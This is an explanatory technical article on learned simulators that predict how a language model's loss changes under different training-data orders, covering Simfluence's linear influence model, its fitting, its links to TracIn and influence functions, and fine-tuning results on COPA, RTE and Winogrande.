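# Learned simulators that predict how a model's loss would change if its training data came in a different order

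## What it means to simulate a training run

A training run simulator is a small, fast model that predicts what a larger model's errors would be at each step of training if its training examples came in a given order. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) proposed the idea as a new form of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

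Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model (trains it a little further on a small set of new texts), first on example A and then on example B, and then measures its error on a test question. The simulator is meant to predict how large that error would have been if B had come first.

A language model computes its output using a long list of numbers called parameters. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is about 0.11, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch, a handful of examples that it processes together, and computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then shifts the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate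 sets the size of the shift. In this literature, a curriculum is the full sequence of batches, which determines which examples the program uses at each step. The term does not imply that easy material comes first.

If the gradients of A and B were fixed arrows, their order could not matter, since adding two arrows in either order leads to the same place. But by the time the program computes the gradient for B, the step on A has already moved the parameters, and the gradient at the new position is a different one. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives the size of the resulting gap for one plain gradient step on each of two datasets:

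$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ stands for the parameters after training on A and then B, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $g$ for a gradient and $H$ for the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. The last term collects smaller corrections. Because of the factor $\eta^2$, halving the learning rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports numerical checks in which the measured gap was within about 1% of the predicted one at learning rates up to 0.01. However, the formula covers only one small step per dataset, while a real run takes hundreds or thousands.

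Practical optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, also carry a memory from step to step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) write out the update of Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, which together form the optimiser state. Each step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate $\eta$. These averages make order matter more, because an early gradient stays in them for more steps than a late one. Suppose Adam used only the first average, started it at zero and let it keep 90% of its old value at each step. After two steps, the first example's gradient would have moved the parameters with a total weight of 0.19 and the second's with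 0.10, so swapping A and B would swap their weights. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that, with such a memory, the gap between two orders is generally proportional to $\eta$ itself, which is far more than $\eta^2$ when the learning rate is small.

### The task, and the cost of doing it exactly

Guu and colleagues state the task as a function. Let $z$ be a test example and $L_t(z)$ the model's loss on it after training step $t$, so that $L_0(z)$ is the loss before the run begins. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$ be a curriculum of $T$ steps, where $c_t$ is the set of training examples in the batch at step $t$. A training run simulator $S$ is then a map

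$$S(c, L_0(z)) \mapsto \hat{L}_1(z), \hat{L}_2(z), \dots, \hat{L}_T(z)$$

in which the hats mark predictions. The output is a loss trajectory: one value for every training step. For the developer's question $T$ is 2. The simulator runs once on the curriculum (A, B) and once on (B, A), from the same starting loss, and the difference between the two values of $\hat{L}_2$ is the answer.

The inputs include no parameters, gradients or optimiser state, although the formulas above show that all of these affect the real outcome. A simulator can learn about their effects only indirectly, from run logs, which record the curriculum of a finished run and the losses measured along the way. Each log supplies an input and the correct output for it, so fitting a simulator is ordinary supervised learning. The developer fits it on past runs and then tests it on held-out runs, which are real runs whose logs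 were not used in the fitting. Guu and colleagues argue that collecting the logs takes little extra work, since developers tend to retrain a model several times before they are satisfied and track its losses anyway. They make an exception for the pretraining of large language models, where one run may take months.

A developer can simulate a new data order perfectly by training the model again in that order and measuring the loss. This is sensible for one question about two examples, but too slow when there are many questions. A set of $T$ batches has $T!$ possible orders, as Yang and colleagues point out, so ten batches alone allow 3,628,800 different runs. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of one dataset. Each took 17 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor, for a total of about 59 processor-days. At an hour per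 run, which is still quick for fine-tuning a language model, the same number of runs would take one machine 34 years. A learned simulator is therefore worth having only if it is orders of magnitude faster than training, and Guu and colleagues aim for seconds instead of hours or days.

### Why order can matter

Redundancy is the simplest reason. If A has already taught the model a fact, the loss on questions about that fact is low, and a second example with the same content can't lower it much further. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early text about quantum computing. Its influence on the final model lasts if few similar texts follow, but ends up small if many do, because the later ones could have taught the same concepts. Two interchangeable examples would leave the final loss about the same in either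 order, but the order would change the step at which the loss falls, and therefore which example seems responsible.

Prerequisites have the opposite effect, making an example worth more because of what came before it. In an illustration from Guu and colleagues, one example teaches that Paris is in France and a later one that France is in Europe. Together they may be enough for the model to learn that Paris is in Europe, though neither is enough alone. The loss on that third statement would then fall only when the model sees the second of the two examples. It is doubtful, however, that language models reliably combine facts this way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four fine-tuned models recalled separately learned synthetic facts perfectly, yet combined them only at chance level unless they could write out the intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026)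 found that the ability to combine facts without writing out that step was only beginning to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments), which answered only about half of the simplest such questions correctly. A model might therefore learn both facts without its loss on the third statement falling.

Forgetting favours the data a model trained on last. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* defines it as the rise in test loss on task A caused by training on task B after training on A has finished. In *Forget About It* (2025), a model learned one instruction task and then trained on a sequence of others. After 2,000 steps, its loss on the first task had risen to the same order of magnitude as that of a model that had never seen the task. Models can forget facts too. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning models on facts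 about new individuals made performance on the individuals from pretraining collapse within the first few hundred steps, and mixing old data back in prevented only part of the decline. If forgetting were the only effect, loss on a test question about A's subject would be lower when B comes first.

### Methods with no place for order

Most attribution methods give each training example a single score for its effect on a given test example. The standard reference point is leave-one-out influence, which is the change in test loss when the model is retrained without the example. Influence functions estimate that change from the gradients and curvature of the finished model. TracIn instead adds up an example's estimated effects at checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Guu and colleagues object that these methods treat the effects of different examples as additive, so they can't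 account for redundancy. Influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so each of a hundred examples of one essential fact can rank below a single example of something minor but unique.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to an assumption in the theory of influence functions, that the order of the data does not affect the result of training. The assumption holds for simple models with one best solution, trained until they reach it. Language models often see each text once and stop training well before any such point. An influence function still gives two copies of a text the same score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) retrained small image classifiers with the data in different orders and everything else fixed, then correlated the influence scores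 between runs. For leave-one-out influence, the correlation was 0.11 on one dataset and 0.004 on a second. Scores from the checkpoint version of TracIn were far more stable, at 0.85 and 0.83. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many runs, which makes them more stable but removes the effect of order that the developer with A and B wants to know about.

Some later methods score each use of an example separately. Wang and colleagues estimate what would happen if a text were missing from a particular step of a particular run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) places this work in a line of research that rejects the assumption that order doesn't matter and measures the effect of each occurrence of an example. These methods account for order, but they estimate the effect of removing an example while the rest of the recorded sequence stays the same.

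Ilyas and colleagues trained all those classifiers to build datamodels, which come closer to simulation because they too learn from the results of many runs. A datamodel takes a list of ones and zeros marking which training examples were present, and predicts the finished model's output on one test example, usually with just a weighted sum. On new random subsets, its predictions correlated above 0.99 with the true outputs, averaged over the randomness of training. The list doesn't record order, so a datamodel must give the same prediction for "A then B" as for "B then A". It also predicts only the end point of a run.

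### Measuring a simulator's accuracy

Guu and colleagues measure a simulator's accuracy in two ways, and *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses both to evaluate a later simulator, GPTfluence. The all-steps error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true loss over every step and every test example. Chai and colleagues also report the mean absolute difference. The final-step rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the predicted and true losses of the test examples at the end of the run. It compares only how the examples rank by loss, so 1 means the two rankings are the same and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

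An invented run of two steps with three test questions shows how the measures behave.

| Test question | Starting loss | True loss, step 1 | True loss, step 2 | Predicted, step 1 | Predicted, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Q | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Five of the six predictions miss by 0.1 and one is exact, so the all-steps error is 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008. The predicted final ranking of P, Q, R matches the true ranking, so the rank correlation is 1.

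The persistence baseline repeats the last known loss, so here it predicts 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 at both steps. Any useful simulator must beat it. Its all-steps error is about 0.25, thirty times the simulator's, but its rank correlation is still 1 because the questions kept the same order of difficulty. If training on other material had raised R's loss to 1.8 by the end, it would have passed Q's, and the baseline's rank correlation would have dropped to 0.5. A high rank correlation is therefore informative only when the ranking changes during the run.

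Some of the published correlations probably reflect an inherited ranking. On a German–English translation task, Chai and colleagues report identical final-step rank correlations for TracIn and Grad-Dot, a cruder score that multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples, at every model size (0.963, 0.981 and 0.997). On a sentiment task with the largest model, the correlations for the same two methods are 0.801 and −0.801. The simplest explanation for the ties is that the translation examples kept their initial ranking and both methods reproduced it. Chai and colleagues compared GPTfluence with TracIn, Grad-Dot and Simfluence, but not with a persistence baseline, which would have settled the question.

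*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts against persistence, a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean absolute error to that of persistence, so 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than persistence, and a negative score means worse. In the invented run, the simulator would score 0.82. The paper's forecasters receive the first fifth of a run, and persistence repeats the last value in that stretch. For a simulator that starts from $L_0(z)$ alone, persistence repeats the starting loss.

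Neither the all-steps error nor the rank correlation measures the effect of order separately from the effect of which examples were used. In the smaller fine-tuning experiments of Guu and colleagues, each run used its own selection of 64 examples from a pool of 100, in its own order. A simulator could therefore score well by predicting the effect of the selection, even if it mispredicted the effect of the order. A direct test would be to train on the same examples in two orders and compare the predicted difference in loss with the actual difference.

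A simulator's accuracy also depends on which loss each prediction starts from. In one-step prediction, the simulator receives the true loss at step $t-1$ and predicts only step $t$. Guu and colleagues fit their simulator, a linear model of each example's effect on the loss, in this way. In free-running simulation, the simulator receives only $L_0(z)$ and the curriculum, and each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an early error carries over into later predictions. One-step prediction is much easier. In the invented run, repeating the previous true loss gives an all-steps error of 0.10, while repeating the starting loss gives 0.25, and the difference widens over a long run in which the loss changes only slightly at each step. A developer asking about a run that has not happened has no true losses to supply, so only free-running accuracy is relevant.

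## Simfluence: a linear model of each example's effect on the loss

Simfluence-Linear, the simulator that Guu and colleagues propose, predicts each loss from the one before it:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on one chosen test example after step $t$, and $c_t$ is the batch at that step. The fitting procedure learns two numbers for each training example $i$ from run logs. $B_i$ is its additive influence, a fixed amount by which it raises or lowers the loss regardless of the current loss. $A_i$ is its multiplicative influence, a fixed proportion by which it scales the current loss. In an illustration from the paper, a batch with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = -2.1$ halves the loss and then lowers it by 2.1. A language model's loss can't be negative, so those values make sense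 only for a loss above 4.2, but the equation can still predict negative losses.

The program simulates a run in milliseconds by starting from $L_0$ and applying the equation once per batch. Each simulator covers a single test example and needs $2n$ learned numbers for a pool of $n$ training examples. A developer with 100 training examples and 50 test questions would fit 50 separate simulators, with 10,000 numbers in total, and nothing learned about one test question would carry over to another.

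The simulator is a Markov process because each prediction depends on the past only through the current loss. K and Søgaard had already argued that influence should be defined relative to the model's state, since a change in test loss depends on that state as well as on the training example. Simfluence-Linear is a crude version of this idea that represents the state of a model with billions of parameters by its current test loss alone. The same equation could predict other quantities that change during training, such as accuracy.

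Guu and colleagues also define two reduced versions. Simfluence-Additive fixes $\alpha$ at 1 and learns only the $B_i$. Simfluence-Multiplicative fixes $\beta$ at 0 and learns only the $A_i$.

### Fitting the numbers to run logs

The fit minimises the squared error of one-step predictions, plus a penalty on large parameters:

$$\sum_{t} \left( L_t - \alpha(c_t) L_{t-1} - \beta(c_t) \right)^2 + \lambda \left( \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 \right)$$

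The sum runs over all logged steps, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

When each batch holds a single example, the problem splits into $n$ small problems, one per example. The developer plots the loss after each step that used example $i$ against the loss before it, and fits the best straight line. The slope is $A_i$ and the intercept is $B_i$. Suppose three uses of an example took the loss from 2.5 to 2.0, from 1.5 to 1.2 and from 0.5 to 0.4, with other examples changing the loss in between. With no penalty, the fit gives $A_i = 0.8$ and $B_i = 0$.

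In larger batches several examples share each change in loss, and the regression has to solve for all of them together. It uses a matrix $X$ with one row per logged step and $2n$ columns. In each row, the first $n$ entries hold the previous loss for every example in the batch and 0 for the rest, and the last $n$ entries hold 1 and 0 in the same pattern. If $y$ lists the losses after each step, the best parameters are

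$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $\hat{w}$ holds all the $A_i$ followed by all the $B_i$. The solution therefore comes from one matrix calculation, without any gradual training of the simulator.

Without the penalty, a unique solution needs at least $2n$ logged steps. With single-example batches, each example must appear at least twice because it takes two points to determine a line. These appearances can come from two passes over the data or from two runs of one pass each. For larger batches, Guu and colleagues construct a curriculum for which $2n$ steps are enough. With a batch size of 4, it divides the examples into groups of five, trains on the five possible batches that leave out one member of each group, then repeats the whole sequence. Two visits to the same batch at different losses determine its $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each example appears in four of its group's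 five batches, so dividing the sum of their $\alpha$ values by four gives the sum of the group's $A_i$. Subtracting one batch's $\alpha$ from this total gives the $A_i$ of the omitted example. The same arithmetic gives the $B_i$.

The paper reports that 20$n$ to 60$n$ training steps were more than sufficient in its experiments, but those figures appear to count uses of examples rather than steps. On the smaller tasks, 20 fitting runs each made four passes over 64 examples from a pool of 100, in batches of four. That comes to 1,280 steps, or 12.8$n$, with each example used about 51 times on average. The same calculation for the largest task gives 5$n$ steps and 20 uses per example. Both step counts are above the minimum of 2$n$, though 5$n$ is not far above it.

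More logs don't help if the loss never changes. Suppose the loss on a test question stays at 2 each time the model trains on some example by itself. Any pair with $2A_i + B_i = 2$ then fits exactly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). From a starting loss of 3, these pairs predict 3, 2.5 and 2. Guu and colleagues state that, in general, a constant loss makes the columns for $A_i$ and $B_i$ multiples of each other, so the two kinds of influence can't be separated using the data. A very weak ridge penalty would select $A_i = 0.8$ and $B_i = 0.4$, the pair with the smallest sum of squares, but that choice would reflect the penalty rather than anything about training. A loss that barely changes causes a milder form of the same problem.

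The penalty has another odd effect, which the paper does not discuss. It pulls both $A_i$ and $B_i$ towards 0, but in a batch of one, an example with no effect on the loss has $A_i = 1$ and $B_i = 0$. When both are 0, the simulator predicts that a step on the example will reduce the loss to 0. Penalising the distance of $A_i$ from 1 instead would avoid this. The developers chose $\lambda$ on two validation runs, which should have kept the pull weak for examples that appear often.

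The simulator is fitted to predict one step at a time, but in use it starts from $L_0$ and feeds each predicted loss into the next prediction. Each step multiplies the error carried over from the previous step by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 at every step, an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.035 after ten steps. In the additive version $\alpha$ is always 1, so old errors never shrink, and errors in the same direction accumulate.

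### When order changes the final loss

The equation gives a direct answer to the developer's question about two examples. Call them 1 and 2, since $A$ and $B$ now stand for parameters, and suppose each forms a batch by itself. The final losses for the two orders are

$$L_{12} = A_2(A_1 L_0 + B_1) + B_2, \qquad L_{21} = A_1(A_2 L_0 + B_2) + B_1$$

Both contain the term $A_1 A_2 L_0$, which cancels when one subtracts the second from the first:

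$$L_{12} - L_{21} = B_2(1 - A_1) - B_1(1 - A_2) = (1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)(F_2 - F_1), \qquad F_i = \frac{B_i}{1 - A_i}$$

This difference follows from Guu and colleagues' equation whenever neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ equals 1, though they do not derive it. A single step on example $i$ can be written as $L_t - F_i = A_i (L_{t-1} - F_i)$. If $A_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the step closes a fixed share of the gap between the current loss and $F_i$, so training repeatedly on that example alone would make the predicted loss converge to $F_i$.

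Suppose the loss starts at 3, with $A_1 = 0.5$, $B_1 = 0.1$, $A_2 = 0.8$ and $B_2 = 0.4$. Each step on example 1 moves the loss halfway to 0.2, and each step on example 2 moves it a fifth of the way to 2.

| Order | Starting loss | After first step | After second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 2 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 2 then 1 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 1.50 |

The gap of 0.18 matches the formula, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.8. Example 2 lowers the loss when it comes first but raises it when it comes second, because by then the loss is below 2. Its effect can therefore change sign even though its two parameters stay the same. The final loss is lower when the example with the lower $F_i$ comes last, which is a simple form of forgetting.

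A developer could check several of the simulator's predictions against real runs. The gap between the two orders does not depend on the starting loss, so it would still be 0.18 if $L_0$ were 1. Later training shrinks the gap, since each further step multiplies it by that step's $\alpha$. After ten more steps with $\alpha = 0.9$, a gap of 0.18 falls to 0.06, so swaps near the end of a run change the final loss most. If every $A_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and each example appears once, swapping two neighbours so that the one with the higher $F_i$ comes first can only lower the final loss. Sorting the examples from highest to lowest $F_i$ therefore gives the lowest predicted loss of all $n!$ orders, regardless of what neighbouring examples teach.

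The predicted final loss depends on the order of the examples only if the simulator includes both additive and multiplicative influence. A purely additive simulator predicts a final loss of $L_0 + B_1 + B_2$, and a purely multiplicative one predicts $A_1 A_2 L_0$. Sums and products don't depend on the order of their terms, so each simulator predicts the same final loss for "1 then 2" as for "2 then 1". The same holds for any number of single-example batches.

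Guu and colleagues illustrate the effect of training order with two examples that each have $A_i = 0.5$ and $B_i = 0$. They point out that whichever example comes second causes the smaller reduction in loss, which additive influence can't represent. But a starting loss of 100 falls to 50 and then 25 in either order, so swapping the examples changes only which one gets credit for the larger drop. A multiplicative simulator can predict a different final loss for a reshuffled run only if batches contain more than one example and the shuffle changes which examples share a batch. With $A$ values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, pairing the first two and the last two multiplies the loss by (0.2 + 0.3) × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55, while pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth multiplies it by (0.2 + 0.5) × (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.63.

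The halving example is also meant to show redundancy, but the equation produces diminishing returns for any two examples that each halve the loss, whether or not their contents overlap. An exact copy of example 1 and an unrelated text with the same $A_i$ have the same effect on the remaining loss. In real training, a copy of a text that the model being trained has already learned thoroughly may do almost nothing, while a text on a different aspect of the question may still help a great deal.

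### Older attribution methods as additive simulators

Simfluence-Additive turns out to contain several earlier methods as special cases. The simplest is the ideal form of TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. For a run with single-example batches, they define the influence of training example $i$ as the total reduction in test loss over the steps that used it:

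$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} (L_{t-1} - L_t)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the set of those steps. The scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

Fitting the additive simulator to the same log, with no penalty, means choosing $B_i$ for each example $i$ to minimise the sum of $(L_t - L_{t-1} - B_i)^2$ over the same steps. The minimum is at the mean change in loss, so $B_i$ equals the TracIn-Ideal score divided by the number of uses, with the sign reversed. If the run uses every example equally often, the two methods rank the examples identically. Averaging TracIn-Ideal over several runs, as K and Søgaard recommend, corresponds to fitting the additive simulator to several logs.

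The example from the line-fitting illustration, which lowered the loss by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, has a TracIn-Ideal score of 0.9 and a $B_i$ of −0.3. The additive simulator gets the total right but predicts a drop of 0.3 each time, while the line with a slope of 0.8 reproduces all three drops. TracIn-Ideal's scores are also unstable because they depend on when an example appears. When K and Søgaard retrained their image classifiers with the data in different orders, the scores correlated at only 0.35 on one dataset and 0.21 on the other, far lower than the correlations for the checkpoint version of TracIn.

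Pruthi and colleagues do not extend the ideal definition to larger batches because they see no obvious way to divide a change in loss among the examples in a batch. Simfluence does this with a regression that compares many batches with different members.

The checkpoint version, TracIn-CP, replaces recorded changes in loss with estimated ones. Its derivation starts from a straight-line approximation of the test loss near a saved checkpoint. If the parameters move away from $\theta_t$ by a small amount $\delta$, then

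$$L(z, \theta_t + \delta) \approx L(z, \theta_t) + \delta^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

where $z$ is the test example and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of its loss. Next, imagine one step of plain gradient descent on training example $z_i$ at that checkpoint, which would move the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Substituting this movement gives

$$\tilde{L}_{t+1}(z) = L(z, \theta_t) - \eta_t \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

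Guu and colleagues call $\tilde{L}$ a hypothetical loss because the real run probably trained on some other example at that point. Suppose a model has two parameters, the training example's gradient is (2, 1), the test example's gradient is (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.05. The dot product of the gradients is 4, so the hypothetical step lowers the test loss by 0.2.

TracIn-CP adds up these hypothetical reductions over all the checkpoints. If they replace the recorded reductions in the additive fit, $B_i$ becomes their average with the sign reversed, so TracIn-CP is also an additive simulator, up to a constant factor. It needs only the checkpoints, so a developer can choose the test example after training has finished. It also works for a training example that the run never used. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the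 straight-line estimates and the actual changes in loss at individual steps. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but language model fine-tuning typically uses Adam or a similar optimiser.

Influence functions fit the same scheme with a different imagined step. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from the final parameters $\theta_T$ and ask how they would shift if one training example counted slightly more. Guu and colleagues reinterpret this as a hypothetical step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose both the direction and the length of the step:

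$$\theta_{T+1} = \theta_T - H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_T)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Substituting this step into the straight-line approximation, and the resulting hypothetical loss into the additive fit, gives

$$B_i = -\nabla L(z_i, \theta_T)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta_T)$$

which is the formula that Koh and Liang derive for the effect of increasing an example's weight. The match concerns the relative sizes of the scores more than their absolute scale. To estimate the effect of removing one of $n$ training examples, Koh and Liang reverse the sign and divide by $n$. With 1,000 examples, the imagined Newton step is therefore a thousand times larger than the removal effect, and a simulated run that used these $B_i$ directly would greatly exaggerate each step.

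When used as simulators, all three methods add a fixed number to the predicted loss each time an example is used, so they predict the same final loss for every order of the same data. TracIn misses the effect of order because its approximation drops terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, and Sweeney's formula for two plain gradient steps shows that the effect first appears in terms of that size. Simfluence-Linear includes such a term. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate $\eta$, $1 - A_i$ and $B_i$ would both be roughly proportional to $\eta$, so changing $\eta$ would leave $F_i$ roughly unchanged and the order gap would be roughly proportional to $\eta^2$.

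Guu and colleagues also define a version of the full linear model that uses hypothetical losses instead of recorded ones, but they report no results for it. Which kind of loss takes less compute depends mainly on the number of test examples. They estimate that computing a gradient takes about twice as much compute as computing a loss, and that for a large training set, Simfluence-Additive needs more compute than TracIn-CP once there are more test examples than checkpoints. Simfluence-Linear needs twice as much compute as the additive version, so with ten checkpoints it starts to need more than TracIn-CP at about five test examples. These estimates exclude the compute used for the training runs themselves.

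### What the equation leaves out

The equation can't represent prerequisites. In the earlier example of Paris, France and Europe, suppose the loss on "Paris is in Europe" is 3, stays there after the model learns either of the two underlying facts alone, and drops to 1 once it has learned both. The logs then show the step on "France is in Europe" leaving the loss at 3 when it comes first and lowering it from 3 to 1 when it comes second. The previous loss is 3 in both cases, so the equation must give the same prediction for both. If the two cases are equally common, the best single prediction is 2, which is wrong by 1 every time, and additional logs wouldn't improve it. Giving each ordered pair of examples its own parameter would allow for such effects, but 100 examples would require 9,900 of these parameters, while the linear model has only 200. Guu and colleagues suggest instead that future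 simulators keep a longer memory of what came before.

This limitation matters less in practice if language models rarely combine separately learned facts, as the experiments with synthetic facts suggest. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that pretraining on texts that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in those texts, but never with questions about anyone else. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the failure to how fine-tuning stores a fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on a person's new country, a model could name the country but still answered follow-up questions as if the old one were correct. When facts were written into the model in a different way, it combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. Cases like the Paris example may therefore be rare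 in ordinary fine-tuning, though not impossible. There is stronger evidence that some broader skills are prerequisites for others. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) reports sets of skills in real data that models learn from fewer examples if they also train on the prerequisite skills.

Simfluence-Linear also cannot fully capture how an example's effect changes with the stage of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to associate animals and plants with their features. The network learned broad categories first and finer ones later. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made it worse at "sparrow" once it was separating mammals from birds. Simfluence-Linear could reproduce that change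 of sign if the loss on "sparrow" fell below the $F_i$ of "dog" in the meantime. It could not reproduce the sharp peaks in influence that Lee and colleagues found at the transitions between stages, because its predicted effect, $(1 - A_i)(F_i - L_{t-1})$, is a linear function of the current loss. It must predict the same effect for an example at any two moments with the same loss, even if the network has learned quite different things by the second.

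Simfluence-Linear also cannot make useful predictions for new examples. It identifies a training example by its index in the pool and ignores the text, so it treats even a copy with one corrected typo as a new example. If an example is absent from the logs, the ridge penalty sets both of its parameters to 0. As described above, the simulator then makes the absurd prediction that a batch containing only that example would reduce the loss to 0. A new test example needs its own simulator, fitted to losses recorded for that example during the training runs. Guu and colleagues propose computing the influences from the texts instead, as Chai and colleagues later did in GPTfluence.

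The learning rate does not appear in the equation either, so changes in it can distort the fitted $A_i$ and $B_i$. Suppose an example lowers the loss by 0.4 early in a run, from 3 to 2.6, but by only 0.2 after the learning rate has halved, from 2 to 1.8. The learning rate explains the whole difference, but a line through the two points has $A_i = 0.8$ and $B_i = 0.2$, so an example with purely additive influence now seems partly multiplicative. If a new run started at a loss of 2 with the full learning rate, the simulator would predict a loss of 1.8 after this example instead of 1.6. Learning rates commonly fall during a run. Chai and colleagues, for instance, lowered theirs linearly in all the runs they logged.

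Leaving out the optimiser state causes a different error. If Adam's running average of gradients keeps 90% of its old value at each step, only about a tenth of an example's gradient takes effect at the example's own step, and the rest follows later. Sweeney calculates that in a window of 16 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 in the final parameters and the last has 0.100. Simfluence-Linear attributes the whole change in loss at each step to that step's batch, including the part due to earlier batches. Random shuffling would average out much of this misattribution over many runs, but the fit would then mostly capture an example's immediate effect and miss the larger effect later.

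Finally, the parameters are valid only for the batch size used in the logged runs, a limit the paper does not mention. Because $\alpha$ is the sum of $A_i$ over the batch, the values of $A_i$ must add up to 1 in a batch that leaves the loss unchanged. The paper's experiments use batches of four, so the typical $A_i$ is around 0.25. If the developer simulates batches of eight with the same parameters, $\alpha$ is about 2 and the predicted loss doubles at every step, rising from 3 to roughly 3,000 after ten steps. Doubling the batch size doesn't do this in real training, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its members' gradients. Defining $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as averages would remove the worst of the problem without changing the model's predictions at a fixed batch size. GPTfluence keeps the sums. Chai and colleagues logged their single-task runs at a batch size of 4 and their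 multi-task runs at 8, so a simulator fitted to one set would need rescaling before it could predict the other.

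## How well Simfluence predicted held-out fine-tuning runs

Guu and colleagues tested Simfluence on fine-tuning runs of two language models, each with about 3 billion parameters. The first, T5-LMA XL, was trained only to fill in and continue ordinary text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues made the second, T0 3B, by training T5-LMA XL further on many language tasks written as natural-language prompts (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021).

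The experiments used COPA, RTE and Winogrande. In COPA, the model chooses which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a given sentence, and in RTE it decides whether one text follows from another (*SuperGLUE*, 2019). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced Winogrande, a collection of problems written by crowdworkers in which the model chooses which of two names belongs in a blank. The model must produce "Yes" or "No" on RTE and write out the correct option on the other two. T0's training mixture contained no tasks of these three kinds.

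Full tuning updates every parameter of the model. IA3, introduced by Liu, Tam and colleagues in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), freezes those parameters and learns a few short vectors that rescale the activations inside each layer. On T0 3B, IA3 trains about 0.02% as many parameters as full tuning, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023). Guu and colleagues applied full tuning to both models and IA3 only to T0.

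Every run used batches of four. For COPA and RTE, each run used 64 examples drawn at random from a fixed pool of 100 and made four passes over them, reshuffling for each pass, for a total of 64 steps. Each Winogrande run used 1,024 examples drawn from a pool of 1,536 and made one and a half passes, for a total of 384 steps. These runs are short compared with the standard recipe of Liu and colleagues, which fine-tunes T0 for 1,000 steps with batches of eight.

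The experiments covered seven combinations of task, model and tuning method, with 32 runs for each. Of each 32, 20 were for fitting the simulator, two for choosing the strength of the ridge penalty and ten for testing. The fitting runs supplied 1,280 logged steps on the two small tasks and 7,680 on Winogrande. A simulator for one test question has two parameters per training example, so there were 6.4 logged steps to fit each parameter on the small tasks but only 2.5 on Winogrande.

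### The comparison with TracIn-CP

With IA3 fine-tuning, Simfluence-Linear clearly outperformed TracIn-CP, the additive method based on gradients at checkpoints. The simulator predicted each run using only the starting loss and the curriculum. The table gives averages over the ten held-out runs.

| Method (T0 3B with IA3) | COPA: all-steps error | COPA: final-step rank correlation | RTE: all-steps error | RTE: final-step rank correlation |
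|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP, 10 checkpoints | 5.873 | 0.448 | 3.317 | 0.040 |
| TracIn-CP, all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 | 3.733 | 0.034 |
| Simfluence-Linear | 1.503 | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

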